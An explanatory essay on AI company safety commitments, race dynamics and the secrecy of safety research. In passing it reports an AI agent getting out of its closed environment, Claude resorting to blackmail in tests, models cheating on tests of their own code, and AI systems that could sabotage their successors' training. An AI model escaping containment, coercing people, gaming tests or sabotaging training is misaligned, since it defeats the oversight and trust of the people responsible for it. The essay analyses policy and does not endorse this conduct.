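# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments can substitute for regulation when safety research is proprietary

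## What AI companies have promised and what regulation does

Since 2023, leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly promised governments that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft and misuse, and hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. These promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law requires them and no regulator enforces them. Most of the companies making them are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

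Governments could require by law what AI companies have promised voluntarily, and a few have begun to. People have long disputed whether they need to. Companies can write and revise a promise faster than a legislature can pass a bill, but they can also drop it faster. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because much of the evidence is proprietary safety research, meaning safety-related methods, test results and incident records that a company keeps from rivals, regulators or the public. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a typical case. In it, the company argues that its protections against weapons-related misuse meet its own standard, but the public version is redacted. Anthropic explains that the internal version has more detail on proprietary company information, matters that could help attackers, and analyses still in progress.

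The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, treats this as a general problem of information asymmetry. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Policymakers often know none of this, although they have to decide whether the promises are enough.

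### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies agreed to:

1. test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
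2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. invest in security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images come from an AI system;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them;
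7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Several of the eight commitments are hard to break, because they promise to "work toward", "invest" in or "prioritise" something without saying how much. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, which excludes GPT-4. The largest gap concerns what happens after a test. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore run every promised test, get an alarming result and release the model without breaking any of the commitments.

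The administration called the document "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to follow it until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so neither presented it as a replacement for law. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

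On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), closed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found, at least on paper. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep below them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

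Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The companies also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They said they should still share such details with trusted bodies, including their governments, but again only as appropriate. The companies therefore wrote protection for proprietary safety research into the commitment and left themselves to judge what was proportionate.

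Some who welcomed the agreement also expected regulation to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it an important step but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

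The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By then the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories, four more than at the start. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices.

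All twelve frameworks describe protections for models in use and provide for their own revision. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and METR found conditions for halting development in eight. It found none in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not bring below the threshold.

### How an if-then commitment works

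Most safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop them in 2023, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both agree to the commitment. The second person thinks it will require little more than some testing.

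The test is the difficult part. If the capability is guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, the direct test would be to give some novices the model and others only a search engine, and see who ends up with a weapon. No one can run that test. Karnofsky describes the substitutes. Testers can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may not have crossed it. Good commitments therefore leave a buffer by bringing the safeguard into force when tests suggest the capability is near.

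OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates all of these parts. The company's Preparedness Framework has two main risk thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in some area of risk needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, in practical terms, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

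In early August OpenAI ran internal tests on Astra and concluded that it could not rule out this level, which triggered the "then" part. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

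In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the relevant weapons threshold. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not.

In these cases, companies accepted some cost and delay because of a promise, and a sceptic has to account for that. The cases also show how much each company decides for itself. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, and under its framework OpenAI judges whether a model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside experts may advise or run their own tests, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The company can also change the terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three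 years. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to alone.

### Six things regulation can do

An if-then commitment could appear word for word in a company policy or in a statute. Karnofsky wrote that regulators might enforce such commitments as well as companies adopt them. The difference between a promise and a law therefore lies less in the wording than in who has to obey it, who can check, who can change it and what follows a breach. Regulation can do six things of this kind:

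1. Cover every developer. A law applies to any company that meets its definition, including one that would rather not take part. A promise reaches only those who make it.
2. Spread safety knowledge, or require it. A government can order companies to report hazards and methods, or can make a safeguard compulsory, so that a company without it has to acquire it.
3. Give outsiders a right to check. An inspector with legal powers can demand records. An evaluator whom a company invites in sees what the company chooses to show.
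4. Change conduct. This means getting companies to do something they would not have done anyway for commercial reasons.
5. Stay in force when it becomes costly. The hard moment comes when a safeguard would delay a valuable model while a rival moves ahead. A company can rewrite its own policy at that point, but it cannot rewrite a statute.
6. Punish a breach, through fines, orders to stop, or liability for the harm.

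A voluntary system is a substitute for regulation only if it does these things about as reliably, even when a company would prefer that it did not. It can use different means. For example, customers might refuse to buy from a company that broke its word, insurers might insist on an audit, or an industry body might expel a member. The White House accord, which six US companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary arrangement of this kind.

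Strength in one function also cannot simply make up for weakness in another, because the functions depend on each other. Someone has to detect a breach before anyone can punish it, and outsiders will struggle to do so if the test results are proprietary. Three companies may not keep a promise for long if a fourth never made it.

Law has to meet the same standard, and it can fail every part of it. Bengio and colleagues list several of the ways. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month, so a rule can be out of date when it takes effect. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by having them compute for longer when they answer, and such a threshold does not count that computation. Firms may move to a country with looser rules. Public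 bodies may lack the technical staff to understand what a company shows them. Courts may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice when one company built the model, another built the product and a third party misused it. A legislature under pressure can weaken a law much as a board can weaken a policy, although the legislature usually has to do so in public and by a vote.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to AI companies' own safety frameworks. California's law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still has a large say in where the thresholds are set.

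A fair comparison considers how well companies keep their promises and how well governments enforce their laws. Comparing an ideal statute with a real company policy makes regulation look better than it is. Critics of regulation make the opposite mistake when they compare the slowest real legislature with a promise that every developer signs and keeps.

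## Whether one company's safety measures can protect the whole industry

An AI company can make its own models safer, but it has no control over its rivals' models. If five companies each build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker needs only one of the five to have poor safeguards. Voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that make them, so even if every signatory kept its word, an attacker could still use a poorly safeguarded model from a company that hadn't signed.

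A simple formula gives a sense of how much it matters. Suppose that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that the probabilities are independent, so that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every developer avoids one is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

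total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means to multiply the terms for all the developers. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

| What five developers do | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All five run a risk of 2% | 9.6% |
| One cuts its risk to 0.2%, the others stay at 2% | 7.9% |
| All five cut their risk to 0.2% | 1.0% |
| The careful one stops altogether, the others stay at 2% | 7.8% |
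| The careful one stops, the other four rise to 2.5% | 9.6% |

The total risk falls by less than a fifth if one of five companies cuts its own risk tenfold, but by about nine-tenths if all five do. If that one company stops altogether, the total falls only slightly further. The benefit of stopping also disappears if the other four become slightly more reckless, perhaps because they are rushing to win its former customers.

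The risks may not be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways and one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, where all five fail together or none does, the total risk is 2% instead of the 9.6% for independent failures. One company's improvement to 0.2% then makes no difference to the total, because the other four still share the flaw. A first catastrophe would also probably change how the remaining companies behaved, or whether governments let them continue.

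In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, has an obvious interest in this being true. But if it is, a careful company lowers the risk from its rivals' systems as well as its own.

The formula also takes each company's risk as given, but the value of one company's caution depends on how the others respond to it, as the last row of the table shows.

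### Why a race makes companies less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of that response. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the race goes as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
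3. Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

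Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut slightly raises the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

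The number of teams is in the bottom half of that fraction, so more teams means less safety. Each team in a crowded race has only a small chance of winning without cutting corners, and therefore has less to lose by cutting them. What the teams know also matters. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
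| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, safety gets worse when all teams' capabilities are public. The strongest team then always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, because above that level the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster.

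Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

In the model's race with five teams that know nothing about capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team switches to complete safety and the others do not react, it wins only about one race in thirty, so the chance of disaster falls to 58%. If all five teams switched, it would fall to zero.

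These numbers depend on harsh assumptions. The model has one race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, the teams cannot make agreements, and no regulator oversees them. Real AI companies release one system after another and can all stay in business, and some safety work also improves their products. The model is most useful for showing which changes would help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

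The paper's finding about secrecy concerns knowledge of who is ahead, which is dangerous in the paper's model. The finding does not cover knowledge of how to make an AI safe, so it gives companies no reason to keep safety methods to themselves. The paper also warns that secrecy about capabilities can damage the trust companies need to reach an agreement.

### When companies have reason to cooperate

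In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, looked at how companies might reach such an agreement. They describe the race as a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does better by holding back effort, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work, and defects if it does not. It can cooperate and still compete as hard as ever on price and quality.

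For two companies there are four possible results. Call a company's payoff A if both cooperate, B if it cooperates and its rival defects, C if it defects while its rival cooperates, and D if both defect. If it believes that its rival will cooperate with probability t, cooperation makes sense when:

t × A + (1 − t) × B > t × C + (1 − t) × D

Five conditions make this more likely, one for each letter. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives everyday examples of some of them:

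- High trust (a higher t): each company expects the others to be careful too.
- Shared upside (a higher A): everyone gains a lot when everyone is careful.
- Low exposure (a higher B): a careful company loses little if a rival cuts corners. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so those who switched had little to fear from one that did not.
- Low advantage (a lower C): cutting corners brings little reward. A manufacturer gains nothing from a non-standard USB connector, because it will not fit most devices.
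- Shared downside (a lower D): everyone suffers if nobody is careful, for example because an accident destroys public trust in the whole industry.

A hypothetical example shows how trust and incentives work together. Two companies each get a payoff of 10 if both cooperate on safety and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. Trust alone is not enough here, because even a company certain that its rival will cooperate does better by defecting. If a regulator imposes a fine worth 3 on any company that defects, the payoff for defecting falls to 9 when the rival cooperates and 1 when it defects. Cooperating is then the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to cooperate. The fine need not be large enough to make cooperating the better choice whatever the rival does, because it also gives each company a reason to expect the other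 to cooperate.

Askell and her co-authors used the same reasoning to explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although these companies also gain from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces had made safety failures expensive for the company responsible. They expected all three to be weaker for AI. They argued that customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and that many of the people it might harm are not customers. They also saw problems with regulation, including regulators who do not understand the technology and companies that can move abroad.

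Askell and colleagues' analysis is less gloomy than the race model in one respect, because companies that interact repeatedly can reward caution and punish its absence, which a single race does not allow. This works only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Askell and colleagues admit that their model assumes each company perfectly understands the other's actions, and that in reality it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. Proprietary safety research adds to this uncertainty. A company that cannot tell whether its rival has run the tests it promised may assume that it has not.

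They also expected close competition among the leading developers to make cooperation harder, as Armstrong and his co-authors had. For this case, they cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Such a promise would end the race, but OpenAI also decides whether a rival is close enough and safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

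### How the companies make the argument

By 2026 Anthropic was using the collective action argument to explain the limits of its own commitments. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did, but the 2026 version dropped that approach. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research. It therefore says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

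Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it is preparing for one it considers likely, so it is justifying the change with a forecast.

Anthropic's policy replaces the unconditional promise with competitor clauses, which make a safeguard depend on what rivals do. They concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. Under a further clause,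 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if this is no harder for Anthropic than it was for the rival, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

None of these clauses requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses do not cover, but has not promised to.

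The other leading companies made related appeals on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that they argue the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. OpenAI said that in September it had paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent got out of its closed environment.

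On the same day, Amodei set out the legislation he wanted. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote him as saying that the only way to ensure universal compliance "is to mandate it in law". They also report that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Hassabis's statement was the vaguest of the three, because he supported a principle and said he looked forward to working with governments but did not ask for any particular rule.

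OpenAI's proposal might increase trust between companies. It would give them a common measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text and would make it easier to see when a rival was approaching a limit. But as Constantin notes, the proposal does not specify who would check that companies followed the rules or what would happen if one did not. The reward for cutting corners would stay the same, and trust cannot offset a high enough reward.

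David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's plan for a different reason. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. Even if he is right that the costs would fall hardest on small firms, one company's caution may still do little to reduce the total risk.

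### How far the argument holds

Recent delays show that a leading company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Besides OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic delayed a stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei wanted more time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both companies remained competitive. But these delays lasted only weeks, so they are little evidence of what would happen if making a model safe took much longer than a rival was willing to wait.

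The illustrative figures were also based on the assumption that all five companies were equally dangerous. A leading developer's models may be far more dangerous than the rest, because they can do things that no other model can. Suppose that the leader runs a risk of 8% and four others run 0.4% each. The total is 9.5%, almost the same as before, but the leader can now greatly reduce it alone. If it cuts its risk to 0.8%, the total falls to 2.4%. If it stops, the total falls to 1.6%, and the other four would each have to become about six times as risky to cancel the benefit.

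There is some reason to think that risk is concentrated in the leading AI companies. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems able to carry out serious sabotage are likely to be a concern first inside major AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If those employees are right, the two companies cannot attribute most of the danger to less careful rivals. But a lead may last only months. A leading company that stops today removes most of today's risk, but the risk returns when a rival builds an equally powerful system. Stopping gains time, which is valuable only if someone uses it to make the next model safer or to get a rule passed.

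A more awkward problem is that the argument can excuse almost any retreat. In the first example, each of the five companies could truthfully say that if it stopped, the total risk would fall only from 9.6% to 7.8%. If all five reason this way, all five continue, and together they cause the full 9.6% risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. He doubts that the industry should be left to police itself. A company that is ahead has less excuse for blaming its pace on others, although its lead in sales does not prove that it has the most capable model.

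Anthropic's policy includes some protection against abuse of the argument that a model adds little to the risk from everyone else's models. The company says it will still acknowledge when such a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If it relies on the argument to go ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, its public risk report must discuss what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report.

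These rules make the excuse more visible and harder to use casually, but outsiders still can't check whether it is true. They would need to know how capable and how safe rivals' unreleased models are, and rivals mostly keep that information private. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of its own competitor clauses applies, and will have to use its judgment. That leaves the decision to a company whose costs depend on it.

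The most optimistic view is that a careful leading company changes what its rivals do, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and they may copy responsible practices to avoid losing staff or customers to a company known for them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice.

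A leader's influence on its rivals can matter more than its own safeguards. Suppose one of the original five companies cuts its risk to 0.2%, and the other four follow its example by cutting theirs from 2% to 1.5%. The total risk falls from 9.6% to 6.1%, and slightly more than half of the improvement comes from the rivals. Later evidence on safety frameworks shows that companies copy each other to some extent. Amodei's account of recruitment is weaker evidence, since he describes the success of his own strategy and gives no figures.

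He also admits that a company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards if it is in the lead, but that taking the lead speeds up the whole field. If the other four companies respond to a faster race by rising from 2% risk to about 2.4%, they cancel out the benefit of the careful company cutting its own risk to 0.2%. The leader's influence also depends on what it is willing to publish. Rivals may want to match a safeguard because it wins over staff and customers, but they will struggle to do so if the leader keeps the details secret.

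## Which safety research companies keep private, and why

Companies keep private some details of how their safeguards work and some of their test results, along with records of what has gone wrong and findings about models they have not released. Each kind of material would help different people and could do different harm if misused. For example, a rival needs to know how a safeguard works to copy it, while a regulator needs the test results to decide whether it is good enough.

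Of all safety research, methods that make models safer are the most useful to other developers. A company might find a way to stop a model from cheating when it tests its own code, or better examples for teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. A rival could use either directly, and everyone exposed to the rival's models would benefit.

Test results are most useful to people who have to judge a company's claims, such as regulators, external evaluators and businesses choosing a model. Other developers could also apply the test methods to their own models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the information that the British and American government AI safety institutes might share with similar bodies abroad. The paper recommends sharing general testing standards by default but being careful with detailed methods, because attackers could use the same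 techniques as testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. It puts pre-release test results in the most sensitive group, partly because they might leak to competitors.

Incident records show how safeguards fail in practice, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files or a user talks a model past its restrictions. Other developers could use them to check their own models for the same faults. With enough records, regulators and insurers could work out how often such failures happen. But a detailed account of a break-in at an AI company might help someone carry out another, so Thurnherr would not share it by default, even among governments.

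Findings about unreleased models are the most useful to governments because they give advance warning. A company can study a model and use it internally for months before the public hears of it. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, call this private development a serious threat to society. Press reports have supplied some of the missing information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

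### What the published record shows

Outsiders can't count a company's unpublished papers, so researchers count the published ones and look for gaps. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "privacy" and "oversight", then used an OpenAI model to pick out the papers about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, including 383 from the companies.

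The companies did publish safety research. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers also cited safety work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than work from any of the universities.

Company research concentrated on models before release, especially on testing and alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend). Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI covered a set of high-risk problems that arise once people use a model, including misinformation, persuasion, false statements, and uses in medicine and finance. None looked at addiction or users who form relationships with a chatbot. In the whole collection, only four papers studied the filters and moderation systems around companies'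 models.

Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial motives. Companies hold the logs that would reveal these problems, and those logs could expose them to lawsuits. But the universities did little better, at 6%, and they have no chatbots to protect. The universities may lack the data, or the topics may attract fewer researchers. The study also left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, where many of their safety test results appear. The 4% figure is therefore a fair guide to what companies write papers about, but we can't infer much from it about what they hide.

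Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Output fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington too, so corporate secrecy can't fully explain the decline.

There is, however, direct evidence that DeepMind changed its policy. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report was based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind also imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The company said at the time that it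 remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

The new rules could easily apply to safety research, though the embargo was not aimed at it specifically. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back both work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's technical secrets might explain delaying a paper about a new method, but not withholding work on a rival's weaknesses.

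Evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from people who have worked there. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws on public statements and private conversations, quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee who wrote in July 2025 that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making biological weapons. "Most of the work which is done isn't published," he added, and he thought OpenAI should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it did publish most of its work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but warned that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

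The essay's account of Anthropic is more favourable. One researcher there said in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another later described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things" but said teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. The essay doesn't name either researcher, and both were describing their own employer.

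### Whether companies now publish less

Recent counts suggest that companies' share of AI research overall has declined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%. If that is a relative fall, the share was still close to 10%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author has dropped notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their code and data better than before. One possible reason is that companies now mainly submit work that no longer gives them a competitive edge.

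The newest companies publish very little in journals or as preprints. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes a study by Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team of all 317 private AI companies that had reached a value of $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, and the 317 companies together accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now publish their research.

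This omission matters even more for safety research. For *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, and used a Google model to guess from each title whether the work concerned safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI up to 2025 and fell clearly at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety research appears. Another objected that companies publish little of their research on frontier language models, so public data can't show how much of that research concerns safety.

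Safety papers make up a much larger share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences than they did in 2023, but most of the growth comes from researchers outside the leading companies. No count yet shows whether those companies publish a larger or smaller share of their safety research than they used to. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that companies were keeping research private that they might once have shared, and that this slowed the exchange of ideas. However, the article was about AI research in general.

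### A simple model of the decision to publish

Suppose that a company has found a safety method and already uses it. It gains from publishing the method if:

sB + R − C > 0

Here B is the benefit to the whole industry when other companies use the method, for example because a disaster that would damage them all becomes less likely. The company's share of that benefit is s. R is what the company gains in reputation by publishing, and C is what it loses, including from any advantage this gives rivals.

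With illustrative values of B = 100, s = 0.2, R = 5 and C = 30, publishing is worth 20 + 5 − 30 = −5 to the company, so it withholds the method. But if 25 of the 30 is an advantage passed to rivals and the other 5 is staff time, the rivals would gain the 25 that the company loses, and the industry as a whole would give up only 5 for a benefit of 100.

The company would publish if its share of the benefit were more than a quarter. If companies divide the benefit equally, they would all publish if there were three of them, but none would if there were five. Having more companies would reduce publishing, much as having more teams usually reduced safety in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

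The same formula covers other cases. The table keeps s at 0.2.

| What the company has found | B | R | C | Value of publishing to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful safety method | 100 | 5 | 30 | −5 |
| The same method, six months later | 70 | 5 | 12 | +7 |
| An alarming problem with no solution | 100 | −20 | 5 | −5 |
| A minor improvement | 2 | 0 | 3 | −2.6 |

The second row shows why a company might prefer an embargo to a permanent ban. As a method ages, rivals gain less from it, and the company eventually benefits more from publishing it than from keeping it private. Until then, the industry loses some of the benefit, because companies may release several models without it in six months.

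The third row covers research that hurts the company's reputation when published. Anthropic attracted hostile headlines in 2025 after reporting that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who said it was much harder to publish there "if you're publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". Yet other developers may need to know about unsolved problems more urgently than solved ones.

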